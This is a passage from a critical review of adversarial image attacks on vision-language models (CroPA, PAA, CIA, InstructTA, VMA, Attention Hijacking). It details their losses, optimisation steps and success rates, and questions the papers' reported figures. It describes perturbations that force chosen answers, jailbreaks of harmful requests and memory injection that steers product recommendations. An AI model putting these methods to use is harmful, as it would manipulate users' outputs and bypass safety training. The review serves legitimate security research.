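Mittal and colleagues attribute the gain to the meaning of the generated picture. They used CLIP, which scores the similarity of images and texts, to compare the perturbation for "bomb" with that word, and the score rose from 21.8 to 23.1. This is a small change for a single target. "Too late" gained as much as "bomb", though it is much harder to draw. Starting from a picture of something unrelated would show whether the gain depends on the picture's meaning or whether any large shift in the encoder's features would produce it.

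### Matching value vectors

The second addition changes the loss. Image patches in a vision encoder take information from one another through attention, much as text takes information from the image in Flamingo. Query and key vectors set the attention weights, and value vectors carry the information.

In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested which of these parts gives an attacker the most influence. They optimised a perturbation against one part at a time and compared the language model's final internal state with its state for the clean image. On LLaVA-1.5, attacking the value vectors in the middle layers lowered the cosine similarity between the two states to 0.41. Attacking the attention weights in the same layers lowered it only to 0.76, and attacking the value vectors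 in all layers at once left it at 0.98. The pattern was weaker on other models. Their attack pushes the middle layers' value vectors as far as possible from their values for the clean image. Mittal and colleagues cite it under an earlier name, Doubly-UAP.

Mittal and colleagues wanted to pull the value vectors towards a chosen point instead, namely the value vectors $V_T$ of a generated picture of the target. They define

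$$\mathcal{L}_V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - \cos(V_i(x+\delta_v), V_T)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CroPA}} - \lambda \mathcal{L}_V,$$

where $i$ runs over the attention heads and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The image perturbation minimises the total.

The minus sign appears to be a mistake. With a single head and $\lambda = 5$, the weight in the paper, a cosine similarity to the target of 0.2 gives $\mathcal{L}_V = 0.8$, and the new term contributes −4.0. At a similarity of 0.9, the term contributes only −0.5. Minimising the total therefore favours the less similar image, the opposite of the stated aim. A plus sign would correct this.

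The pseudo-code adds up the cosine similarities rather than one minus each similarity. The contributions are then −1.0 and −4.5, so minimisation does favour the more similar image. But the pseudo-code has a different sign problem, because it moves the prompt perturbation in the direction that *lowers* the loss. The prompts would then help the image to produce the target text, which CroPA is designed to prevent. The README uses the same sign as the equations, gives $\lambda$ as 0.5, and warns that values of 1 or more may harm transfer between prompts. These documents do not show which version produced the results.

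For the target "bomb", the only one tested, the overall ASR on BLIP-2 rose from 84% to 97%. Captioning improved most, from 70% to 98%. The Contextual Injection Attack, another group's method, scored 42% in the same comparison. The gain may be smaller for a phrase such as "not sure", which is harder for an image generator to draw than a bomb.

On OpenFlamingo the reported rise is from 82% to 93%, but the baseline is doubtful. Three of CroPA's four task scores there exactly match Multi-P's scores on BLIP-2 for a different target, "very good". Three of Multi-P's four OpenFlamingo scores also match its BLIP-2 scores for "too late". In both cases only the classification score differs. This looks like a copying error, so the BLIP-2 results are better evidence for value-vector matching.

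*CroPA++*, a 2025 workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, presents the new start, the value-vector term and the training on mixed images together. It also reports consistent gains.

### Mixing images during training

The third addition aims for a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that works on any photograph. CroPA takes about seven minutes per image, and using one perturbation for all images would save much of that time. Luo and colleagues had suggested optimising over many images to find one. Mittal and colleagues tried this and then added two ways of varying the training images.

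SCMix averages two random crops of one photograph, then blends the result with a second photograph in a ratio of 70 to 30. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Both methods make it harder for the perturbation to depend on details of a particular scene.

On photographs not used for training, the shared perturbation had an untargeted ASR of 44% without mixing, 56% with CutMix and 71% with SCMix. Mittal and colleagues explain in one part of the paper why CutMix should outperform SCMix and in another why SCMix does better, so neither explanation deserves much weight.

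The size of the gain is also uncertain. The reproduction reports the best score from any iteration and the best of several blending ratios, which favours whichever method has more settings to try. Every score for classification and captioning is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test of only 20 cases per task. Some of the untargeted successes may be harmless changes of wording, and random noise of the same strength would have given a useful baseline.

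### Transfer to other models

Mittal and colleagues also made images on one model and tested them on another, again without requiring the target text:

| Untargeted ASR, model attacked → model tested | Multi-P | CroPA | CroPA with value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 → InstructBLIP | 23% | 51% | 69% |
| BLIP-2 → LLaVA | 9% | 30% | 53% |
| BLIP-2 → OpenFlamingo | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| InstructBLIP → BLIP-2 | 12% | 23% | 49% |
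| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 5% | 13% | 36% |
| InstructBLIP → OpenFlamingo | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| OpenFlamingo → BLIP-2 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| OpenFlamingo → InstructBLIP | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| OpenFlamingo → LLaVA | 2% | 4% | 10% |

Luo and colleagues found that CroPA had a success rate of 8% when transferred from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP. They counted only exact matches with the target text, whereas the new figure of 51% counts any changed answer, so the difference does not show that the attack transfers six times better than they thought. Suppose the target is "unknown" and a model answers "three" to a question about the clean image. Changing the answer to "four", "three cars" or "unknown" would count as an untargeted success, but only "unknown" would count as a targeted one. The same set of images could score 8% on the targeted measure and 51% on the untargeted one if 8 answers in every 100 became the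 target text and another 43 changed in some other way.

The lowest rates in the table are hard to believe if any change of wording counted as a success. A rate of 1% would then mean that 99% of answers, including captions, stayed exactly the same despite a perturbation of up to 16/255. In a second set of results in the appendix, for images made on OpenFlamingo and tested on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, every rate is zero. Mittal and colleagues may have used a stricter criterion for some of the tests, but they do not mention one.

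If the criterion was the same within each row, the value-vector term helped in all nine cases. Mittal and colleagues argue that the term works best when the two models share a vision encoder, which they say is why images made on BLIP-2 transfer better to InstructBLIP than to OpenFlamingo. However, the README lists the same encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, for all the models.

The README is probably wrong about the vision encoder in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The paper's settings for BLIP-2 use value vectors from layers 14 to 29, but CLIP ViT-L/14 has only 24 layers. Kim and colleagues list EVA-CLIP as the encoder for InstructBLIP, and it fits the layer numbers. If so, the new starting perturbation for BLIP-2 matched features in an encoder that BLIP-2 does not use, since the appendix gives CLIP ViT-L/14 for that step.

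Even with this correction, a shared encoder does not explain the transfer rates in the table. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use CLIP ViT-L encoders, yet only 10% of attacks transferred from OpenFlamingo to LLaVA. The rate from BLIP-2 to LLaVA, which use different encoders, was 53%. Something else must matter, such as how each model connects its encoder to its language model or how easily its answers change.

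### The claimed trade-off

Mittal and colleagues conclude that transfer across prompts conflicts with transfer across images and models. In their words, a perturbation optimised for one "inevitably sacrifices effectiveness in others".

The reproduction's own results count against a conflict between transfer across prompts and transfer to new images and models. CroPA transfers better than Multi-P across prompts, and it also transfers better between models in all nine rows of the table. On BLIP-2, the value-vector term raised the success rate on the original model and on every other model tested. CroPA's poor results on new images and models show a limit of what the attacker optimised for.

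Showing a trade-off would require keeping the perturbation limit fixed, gradually shifting the weight from one goal to the other, and checking whether the second improves only as the first gets worse. Mittal and colleagues did not report such an experiment. The closest evidence is a warning in the README about large values of $\lambda$, given without figures.

Kim and colleagues provide a partial counterexample. They optimised a single perturbation on 200,000 photographs, using only the vision encoder and no text. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on VQA-v2 from 80% to 0.3%, and the original LLaVA's from 57% to 2%. It therefore worked across images, questions and two models that share an encoder. A perturbation made for InstructBLIP's encoder had a much weaker effect, reducing that model's score from 76% to 47%.

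However, Kim and colleagues only tried to make the answers wrong. Making many models give the *same chosen* answer to any question about any image is harder, and a trade-off could still appear there. In *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to make attacks transfer across both models and prompts, because they think existing attacks fit too closely to the model and prompt used to make them.

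## Other ways of training one image across many prompts

At least four other published attacks are designed to make one image work under many instructions. Only one of them, SPARTA, learns prompt vectors like CroPA. The other three optimise only the image. InstructTA uses reworded instructions, the Prompt-Agnostic Attack (PAA) combines gradients from many instructions, and the Contextual Injection Attack (CIA) promotes the target word throughout the model's input as well as in its answer.

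### SPARTA: a learned text context

*SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) attacks medical VLMs, which answer questions about images such as scans. Like CroPA, it optimises the image and text against each other, but it alters the image's frequencies. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture, and changing the strength of one wave changes pixels across the whole image.

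The text side is a "learnable text context" that competes with the image in a max-min optimisation. Hanif (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Medical Imaging Models*, a doctoral thesis, describes what appears to be the same attack. The max-min order fits an untargeted attack on the model's original answer $y$. If the context vectors $c$ stand beside the instruction's embedding $e$, as a soft prompt does, the objective would be

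$$\max_{\delta_v} \min_{c} \; \mathcal{L}(x + \delta_v, [c; e], y).$$

Optimising the context this way requires white-box access. Across three medical VLMs and four sets of medical questions, SPARTA's average attack success rate was 67%, compared with 62% for the baseline. The lead is small, and the averages do not show how much of it comes from the learned text and how much from the frequency changes.

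### InstructTA: reworded instructions and a known encoder

*InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) assumes a weaker attacker, who knows which vision encoder the victim's model uses but has neither its language model nor its instructions. This setting, which the paper calls gray-box, is realistic when a company builds a product on a public encoder and keeps the rest private.

An attacker without access to the language model cannot compute the loss on a target text $T$, so InstructTA matches image features instead. Stable Diffusion turns $T$ into a picture $x_T$. The attacker then uses GPT-4 to guess an instruction to which $T$ would be the response and to reword it nine times, giving ten instructions.

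The attacker's local model $M$ consists of the vision encoder and Q-Former from InstructBLIP. This Q-Former takes the instruction as an input, so the features it extracts depend on what the user asks. For an altered image $x'$, the objective is

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{i,j} \, \| M(x', p_i) - M(x_T, p_j) \|_2^2 \; - \; f(x') \cdot h(T).$$

At each step the attacker draws two of the ten instructions at random, $p_i$ for the altered image and $p_j$ for the generated picture. The first term pulls the two sets of features together. The second term rewards an image that resembles the target text, using paired image and text encoders $f$ and $h$, such as those in CLIP.

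Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs, changing pixel values by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested them on six models. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged that the answer and the target described the same things, a much looser criterion than CroPA's exact match.

| Targeted ASR | Best earlier attack | InstructTA |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41% | 52% |
| InstructBLIP | 23% | 30% |
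| MiniGPT-4 | 13% | 16% |
| CogVLM | 7% | 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2% | 4% |
| Otter | 2% | 4% |

BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all use the same encoder as the attacker's local model, yet the attack success rate ranges from 52% down to 16% across them, so knowing the encoder is evidently far from enough to make the attack reliable. For the other three models, only the text-matching term used the victim's own encoder.

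It is unclear how much the reworded instructions contribute. Without the text-matching term, going from one instruction to ten raised InstructTA's result on BLIP-2 from 32% to 47%, which suggests that rewording helps a lot. With the term, the result rose only from 50% to 52%. The two components may have largely the same effect, so that adding either one to the other helps little. The best earlier attack on BLIP-2 reached 41% by matching features without any instruction.

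The test instructions were also easy to transfer between, because all 11 ask for a description or interpretation of the whole image (for example, "What does this picture represent?"). When Wang and colleagues shuffled them among the targets to test transfer, the ASR on BLIP-2 rose slightly, to 56%. This shows that the image survives a change of wording, but it is little evidence that the image would survive a change of task, such as counting cars, which CroPA's general questions test.

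A larger perturbation increases the attack success rate only up to a point. On BLIP-2, the rate was 60% at limits of both 16 and 64. The picture that Stable Diffusion generates from the target text may be one of the constraints. For a text with two giraffes, a man and a woman, it drew three giraffes and one man, and the attacked model's answer mentioned giraffes but left out the people.

### PAA and gradient instability

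Fu, Liu and colleagues return to white-box access and fixed target texts in *Say What I Want! Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision Language Models*. They argue that varied training prompts can interfere with each other. For example, raising a pixel's red value might make "unknown" more likely after a counting question but less likely after a request for a caption. An attack that alternates between the two instructions would raise the value by one step, then lower it by one step, and make no progress.

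Fu and colleagues call this gradient instability. They measure it by the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which is negative when the two point in broadly opposite directions. Single-P, Multi-P and CroPA sometimes had negative values, while PAA's gradients were more consistent.

PAA divides the training prompts into $M$ small batches. For each batch, the attacker makes a temporary copy of the current image and takes $K$ steps on it, recording the gradient each time and scaling it to unit length so that no batch dominates. The attacker then discards the copies and uses the recorded gradients $g^{(m,k)}$ for a single step on the real image:

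$$\delta_v \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta_v - \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g^{(m,k)}\Big)\Big).$$

In the example of the red value, the average keeps whichever effect is stronger, and the value moves steadily in one direction. The instructions stay as typed. (The printed formula for $g$ takes the gradient's absolute value, which would erase its direction, so this is probably a misprint.)

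Fu and colleagues used 65 training prompts, of which 50 were general questions, and 285 separate test prompts. The perturbation limit was 16/255. For the target "unknown", the average ASR over the four kinds of instruction was:

| ASR, target "unknown" | Single-P | Multi-P | CroPA | PAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 9.0% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 99.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 21.5% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 100% |
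| OpenFlamingo | 10.5% | 2.8% | 12.5% | 83.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.3% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 23.3% |

They also tested transfer between prompts by having five volunteers each look at 50 altered images and write any three questions about each one. With PAA, BLIP-2 answered "unknown" to all 750 questions, InstructBLIP to 98% and OpenFlamingo to 91%. With CroPA, the figures were 47%, 28% and 6%. The volunteers had no part in choosing the training prompts, so PAA's success on these three models is hard to attribute to a convenient test set.

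LLaVA is the exception. PAA's ASR on LLaVA ranged from 8.5% for "drug" to 35% for "cat", and was 21% on the volunteers' questions. On VizWiz, a second set of images, CroPA did one point better than PAA on LLaVA. Fu and colleagues attribute LLaVA's resistance to safety training in its language model. This is doubtful, since safety training does not teach a model to avoid the word "cat". InstructBLIP's language model, like LLaVA's, is also a version of Vicuna, and PAA succeeded on InstructBLIP almost every time.

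PAA's large lead over CroPA may come more from extra computation than from gradient stability. Fu and colleagues ran PAA for 200 outer steps and plotted the other attacks over 200 steps. Each of PAA's outer steps goes through all 65 prompts at least twice, for a total of at least 26,000 prompt gradients. The original CroPA uses one prompt per step, for a total of 200. Luo and colleagues found that CroPA needed about 500 steps to pass 60%, and it eventually reached 74% on OpenFlamingo, compared with 12.5% in Fu and colleagues' comparison.

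Other details support the same conclusion. The earlier attacks seem not to have fitted even their training prompts. In Fu and colleagues' plots for BLIP-2, the average loss on those prompts starts at about 8.5 for Single-P, 10 for Multi-P and 14 for CroPA, and near 0 for PAA. Fu and colleagues write that the earlier attacks overfit the training prompts, but an overfitted image would have a low loss on them. Single-P also had negative similarities between successive gradients. It uses the same instruction at every step, so differences in meaning between prompts cannot be the only cause. Steps that overshoot would also produce negative similarities.

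Removing PAA's inner loop gives scores identical to Multi-P's on all four models, so the experiment apparently removes both the batching and the extra gradients and cannot separate their effects. A fairer comparison would give Multi-P and CroPA as many gradients as PAA, or average all 65 prompts at every step. Fu and colleagues expect such large batches to generalise poorly, but they do not report trying them. They acknowledge that PAA takes more computation, but argue that this matters little to an attacker who can prepare images in advance.

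Randomly rotating the altered image cut PAA's attack success rate on BLIP-2 from 100% to 58%, and CroPA's from 49.5% to 28%. Both attacks lost about two-fifths of their successes, although Fu and colleagues describe PAA's loss as much smaller.

### CIA: putting the target into the context

CIA is based on a different explanation of why attacks fail on new prompts. A language model predicts the next token at every position in its input, including the visual tokens and the instruction, but only the predictions after the instruction become the answer. In *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) examined the unused predictions for a picture of a cat altered to produce the answer "dog". These predictions still mostly related to the cat.

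They therefore optimise the image with a loss of three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\big(\beta \mathcal{L}_v + (1-\beta)\mathcal{L}_t\big) + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_o.$$

$\mathcal{L}_v$ is low when the model predicts the target word at every visual position. $\mathcal{L}_t$ is low when it predicts a sentence such as "this image shows a dog" at the text positions, and $\mathcal{L}_o$ is the usual loss on the answer. The main experiments use $\alpha = \beta = 0.6$, which gives the three parts weights of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40. The attack needs white-box access and does not learn any prompt vectors.

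BLIP-2 places the image before the instruction, so its predictions at the visual positions are the same whatever instruction follows, and any progress on the visual part, $\mathcal{L}_v$, carries over to every prompt. That progress does not guarantee the answer the attacker wants, however. On BLIP-2, CIA reached an ASR of only 49% with the visual part alone and 45% with the text part alone, about the same as Multi-P's 47%. With both parts, it reached 83.5%.

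Yang and colleagues tested 21 one-word targets, with 2,000 iterations and a perturbation limit of 16/255. They took their prompts from CroPA's list but do not say which ones they held out. CIA beat CroPA on all three models, by 83.5% to 67.5% on BLIP-2, 62% to 41% on InstructBLIP and 59% to 34% on LLaVA-1.5. Its lead on BLIP-2 was largest for questions, at 72% to 48%.

CIA worked best for things a picture can show. Its ASR on BLIP-2 was 92.5% for common objects and 73% for words such as "sure" and "sorry". For "bad" it was 37%, compared with CroPA's 62.5%. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left the image unchanged and put a false description before the instruction. BLIP-2 gave the false answer in 74% of tests for "dog" and 11% for "unknown".

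### Conflicting results for CIA and CroPA

Mittal and colleagues compared the same two attacks on BLIP-2 and found nearly the reverse, with an average of 37% for CIA and 80% for CroPA. These averages may cover different targets from Yang and colleagues' 21 words, but both groups also report results for "bomb":

| ASR on BLIP-2, target "bomb" | Multi-P | CroPA | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 54% | 71% | 94% |
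| Mittal and colleagues | 76% | 84% | 42% |

The choice of target therefore does not explain the conflict. The model and the perturbation limit do not explain it either, because both groups used BLIP-2 with the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT language model and reported a limit of 16/255.

The mix of prompts explains very little of the gap between the two papers' results. Mittal and colleagues include questions about particular photographs, so questions make up half of their overall score, compared with a third of Yang and colleagues' score. Leaving out the image-specific questions and weighting the other three tasks equally would raise CIA only from 42% to 46%, and CroPA would still be at 82%. Even on captioning, its best task in the reproduction, CIA scored 55%, against 99% in Yang and colleagues' test.

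Scoring could explain part of the difference. Mittal and colleagues require the exact target text. Yang and colleagues count cases in which the image "successfully misleads the model", but give no rule for matching. One of their examples of CIA's output is "A dog in this image", which an exact-match test for "dog" would reject. If CIA often produces such sentences, a strict rule would lower its score a lot. But a stricter rule cannot raise the score of the same images, so it does not explain why CroPA did better in the reproduction.

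CroPA may have had unfavourable settings in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They give a learning rate of 0.05 for the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a step of almost 13/255, which covers most of the permitted range in one move, while Luo and colleagues used 1/255 in their step-size experiment. Yang and colleagues do not say whether CroPA had the same large step, or how many instructions it trained on. Published scores for "unknown" on BLIP-2 show how much such choices can matter:

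| ASR on BLIP-2, target "unknown" | Single-P | Multi-P | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 34% | 71% | 86% |
| Yang and colleagues | 13% | 33% | 55% |
| Fu and colleagues | 21.5% | 46% | 49.5% |

For one target on one model, CroPA's score varies by 36 points between research groups. That is more than twice CIA's reported average lead over CroPA on BLIP-2, which is 16 points. All three attacks scored lower in the two later papers, which suggests harder tests or weaker optimisation rather than a problem specific to CroPA.

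CIA may in turn have had unfavourable settings in the reproduction. Yang and colleagues filled the text positions with meaningless characters, but their choice of character only moved the ASR between 82% and 89%, which is too little to explain a drop to 42%. The loss weights are a more plausible cause. Removing either the visual or the text part of the loss left CIA at 45–49%, close to what Mittal and colleagues found, so a mistake in one of these parts would produce roughly the observed score, though this is speculation without direct evidence.

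None of these differences settles the conflict. Each group had a reason to want its result, since Yang and colleagues were presenting CIA and Mittal and colleagues were presenting improvements to CroPA. The reproduction's tables also appear to contain copying errors, which makes its results less reliable. Code for both attacks is public, so a third group could run them on the same photographs and held-out prompts and score the answers under both an exact and a looser rule.

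## Attention Hijacking: why attacks fail when the question changes

Most of the scores so far are averages over a fixed mix of questions and captions, so they do not show how quickly an attack weakens as the new instruction becomes less similar to the one used to make the image. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Attention Hijacking* by testing each altered image at three levels of similarity to the original question. They also looked inside the model for a difference between questions on which the attack worked and those on which it failed, and based a new attack on what they found.

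### Three distances from the original question

The tests use 100 photographs, each paired with a question. The easiest test repeats the question used to make the altered image, for example one about the warning on a cigarette packet. The others use either five similar questions per image, reworded by GPT-4o, or five unrelated questions taken from other photographs, so a question about a child's expression might accompany the image of the packet. The five target texts range from "None." to a 17-word apology. The perturbation limit is 16/255, and an attack succeeds only if the output matches the target exactly.

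On InternVL-2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary PGD succeeded in 92.8% of tests when the question stayed the same, 34.1% when it was replaced with a similar one and 3.5% when it was replaced with an unrelated one. Rewording the question eliminated almost two-thirds of the successes. The table also includes a newer method, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA).

| ASR for same / similar / unrelated questions | PGD | VMA |
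|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | 93% / 34% / 4% | 94% / 4% / 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27% / 12% / 2% | 86% / 15% / 0.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69% / 52% / 24% | 99% / 51% / 9% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96% / 83% / 30% | 98% / 19% / 0.1% |

The size of the drop also depends on the images and questions. With VQA-v2 images, PGD's rates on InternVL-2.5 were 92%, 65% and 15%.

A separate group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), designed VMA to control every token of the output in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*. VMA writes each colour value as a smooth function of an unrestricted number $z$, which keeps the value between its lowest and highest permitted values without a projection step. For a red value of 120 and a limit of 16, the formula is $104 + 32\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which always lies between 0 and 1. At $z = 0$ the value stays at 120,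 and at $z = 2$ it is about 132. The attacker adjusts $z$ with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each number. With GPT-4o as the judge, VMA produced the chosen output in 90% of tests on four models. There was much less evidence for transfer between prompts, with only a few pairs of questions on the same topic.

On all four models in the graded tests, VMA fits the original question better than PGD but does worse on unrelated questions. A better optimiser does not solve the problem by itself, and may make it worse by fitting the image more closely to one question.

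Exact matching makes these tests strict, and a looser rule can give very different results. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) compared answers to clean and altered photographs in 6,615 pairs. A simple text comparison showed that the attack had disturbed 66.4% of the answers, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the attacker's target, and two contained it verbatim. Even the 66.4% mostly reflects the choice of models, since BLIP-2's answers never changed and the other models' answers almost always did. The attack uses a separately trained network to transfer the target to new photographs, and this step probably loses much of it. The 0.756% is therefore a poor guide to attacks that optimise each photograph directly.

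An instruction's effect can also change because of the conversation before it. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) altered images so that a model would recommend a particular phone or stock when asked for advice, but otherwise behave normally. They varied the length of the conversation during optimisation, up to 8 turns, and tested the images on conversations of up to 27 turns. They also tested reworded advice questions and conversation topics not used in the optimisation. With changes to the image limited to 8/255, the attack could still work after more than 25 unrelated turns. In this attack, an unrelated question should *not* produce the target, so a test counted as a failure if the target appeared in any answer before the advice question.

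### Attention in successful and failed attacks

While running PGD on InternVL-2.5, Wang and colleagues compared the response tokens' attention weights on the image with those on the question. Each attention head's weights add up to 1.

As the attack progressed, a few attention heads in the middle layers shifted their weight from the question to the image, while most continued to give more weight to the text. The few image-dominated heads kept this pattern when the attack worked on a new question and lost it when the attack failed.

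This suggests that attacks may fail because an image made for one question can rely on both the perturbation and that question's tokens to produce the target, and a new question removes those tokens. The perturbation's effect then depends on the instruction, like that of $v_1$ in the toy example for CroPA. Changing the question would do less harm to an attack whose image produces the target mostly through its own tokens.

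The plots are limited evidence for this because they show example questions and a single layer rather than a count over all the tests. A more basic problem is that they cover the first eight tokens the model generated, which belong to the target text after a successful attack and to some other answer after a failed one. The model may attend to different positions when it generates a stock refusal than when it describes a cigarette packet, so the attention pattern could have changed *because* the attack failed. Supplying the target text as the response to both questions and comparing the weights again would remove this difference.

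### The attention penalty

Attention Hijacking adds a term to the usual loss on the target text. For layer $l$, head $h$ and target token $y$, let $\bar{A}_{\text{img}}$ be the average weight on an image token and $\bar{A}_{\text{txt}}$ the average weight on a question token. The new term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{AR} = \sum_{(l,h)} \sum_{y} \max\left(0,\; r - \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{img}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{txt}} + \tau}\right)^2,$$

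where $r = 1.5$ and $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is a hinge loss, which penalises a ratio below the threshold $r$ and is zero above it.

Suppose an image has 256 tokens and a question has 20. For one head and one target token, the image receives a total attention weight of 0.32 and the question 0.04, with the rest going to other positions. The average weight per token is 0.32/256 = 0.00125 for the image and 0.04/20 = 0.002 for the question, so the ratio is 0.625. This is 0.875 below 1.5, so the penalty is 0.875² ≈ 0.77. If the image's total rises to 0.384 and the question's falls to 0.02, the averages become 0.0015 and 0.001. The ratio is then 1.5 and the penalty is zero.

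The loss compares average weight per token, so an image with many more tokens than the question needs far more total weight than the question to count as "image-dominant". In this example, a threshold of 1.5 requires the image to have about 19 times as much total weight as the question. The image started with eight times as much, so the loss still penalised the starting position.

Wang and colleagues apply the penalty to a random 40% of the heads in every layer. They also optimise over two rewordings of the original question. The attack runs for 300 steps, and they divide the step size by ten after every 100. They found that a fixed step size made the attack alternate between success and failure late in the run.

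| ASR of Attention Hijacking | Same | Similar | Unrelated | Unrelated, VQA-v2 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 98.0% | 89.0% | 64.5% | 68.4% |

Changing the question hardly affects the attack's success on InternVL-2.5. On the other three models, the attack still loses a quarter to a third of its successes on unrelated questions, though it does far better than PGD or VMA. The attention plots and most of the follow-up experiments use InternVL-2.5, so the explanation has been examined most closely on the model where the method works best.

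Those follow-up experiments mostly use one target, a short refusal. With a perturbation limit of only 4/255, the ASR on unrelated questions was still 74%. Adding noise to the image, or compressing, rotating or cropping it, lowered the ASR on these questions from 99.6% to between 62% and 74%. When used for jailbreaking, the attack succeeded on 94% of harmful requests not used to make the image, compared with 46% for PGD. Like the other attacks in the comparison, it transferred poorly to other models.

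### Cause or correlation?

Removing parts of the method gives stronger evidence than the plots. These results are for InternVL-2.5 and the refusal target:

| Version | Same | Similar | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one question | 80% | 23% | 1% |
| PGD, three questions | 85% | 30% | 12% |
| Attention Hijacking without the attention term | 100% | 91% | 14% |
| Attention Hijacking with one question | 100% | 99% | 96% |
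| Attention Hijacking, complete | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The version without the attention term already succeeds on 91% of similar questions, so most of the improvement there comes from better optimisation. On unrelated questions, the attention term raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 14% to 99.6%. The ASR on these questions increases with the term's weight in the total loss, from 23% at a weight of 0.001 to 89% at 0.01 and 99.6% at 1.

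So the attention term improves transfer, at least on this model and target. The attention pattern itself may not be the reason, since any extra constraint on the image might discourage solutions that fit only one question.

Wang and colleagues tried three other ways of moving attention to the image. Maximising the ratio with no threshold gave 93% on unrelated questions, and requiring a fixed difference between the two averages gave 73%. Targeting zero attention to the question gave only 20% on unrelated questions. On similar questions it gave 71%, compared with 91% without any attention term.

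The paper concludes that attention reallocation is the key factor, but the last result fits this poorly. If attention to the image were enough, the most extreme version should do well. However, that version also pushes the model to spread its attention evenly over the whole picture, which may make it harder to produce the target. The paper does not report how much attention the image received under each version, which would help settle this.

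It also offers a mathematical argument. Let $\Delta$ be the margin by which the target token's score exceeds that of its nearest rival. Under some simplifying assumptions, for a new question,

$$\Delta \ge \alpha \sum_{\text{image}} A \;-\; \gamma \sum_{\text{question}} A \;-\; \beta,$$

where each sum is the total attention to that part of the input. More attention to the image raises the guaranteed margin, and more attention to the question lowers it. The argument shows how the method could work, but nobody has measured the constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and a large $\beta$ would make the guarantee empty.

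The argument also treats the question's tokens only as a disturbance, but they can carry information about the image. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked a 76-billion-parameter InternVL2 model to describe photographs. The instruction made up less than 5% of the tokens but received over 60% of the attention from the response. They then blocked particular attention links, a method called attention knockout, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the objects in the new description matched those in the original. When the response could not attend to the image directly, the score was still 0.4, because the instruction's tokens had already absorbed information from the image. When the instruction's tokens could not attend to the image, the score fell to zero.

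A perturbation could therefore influence the response through the question's tokens. If so, it might fail on a new question because the new tokens pick up less of the perturbation, regardless of how much the response attends directly to the image.

Wang and colleagues don't report a causal test of the attention explanation for their images, but knockout could provide one. An experimenter would take an image that works on a new question, reduce the response's attention to that image to a normal level and check whether the target disappears. The opposite test would impose the image-dominant pattern on a failed PGD attack and check whether the target returns. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) uses knockout to block links between the image, the question and the position where the answer begins. For text-only models, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found in *Universal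 Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) that attack suffixes which work on more instructions also dominate attention more. They supported a causal role for this dominance by both blocking and restoring the flow of information.

### No direct comparison with CroPA

The experiments don't compare Attention Hijacking with CroPA, PAA or CIA. The baselines are PGD, MIM (a version of PGD with momentum) and VMA. Only VMA is recent, and none was designed to transfer between prompts.

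The nearest substitute for Multi-P is PGD with three questions, which works in much the same way. But the three questions are rewordings of one another, so they provide little of the variety that helps an image generalise. Luo and colleagues used ten instructions on different subjects, and a fair test would at least give the baselines a similar list.

Scores from separate papers cannot replace a direct comparison. On LLaVA-1.5, Fu and colleagues measured 18.5% for CroPA with the target "unknown", whereas Attention Hijacking reached 67.4% on unrelated questions. The targets and questions differ, and CroPA was probably run for too few optimisation steps. The baseline scores in *Attention Hijacking* are also somewhat inconsistent. On similar questions, MIM scores 14% in one table and 53% in another, apparently with the same settings. Even the higher figure is far below Attention Hijacking's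 99.6%, but a discrepancy this large could matter in a comparison with a stronger attack.

The paper shows that an attacker can get broad transfer by training on a single question, without a list of instructions or an opponent to train against. Training on more questions did not always help. With the attention term in place, the attack succeeded on unrelated questions 96% of the time after training on one question, 99.6% after three and 92% after six.

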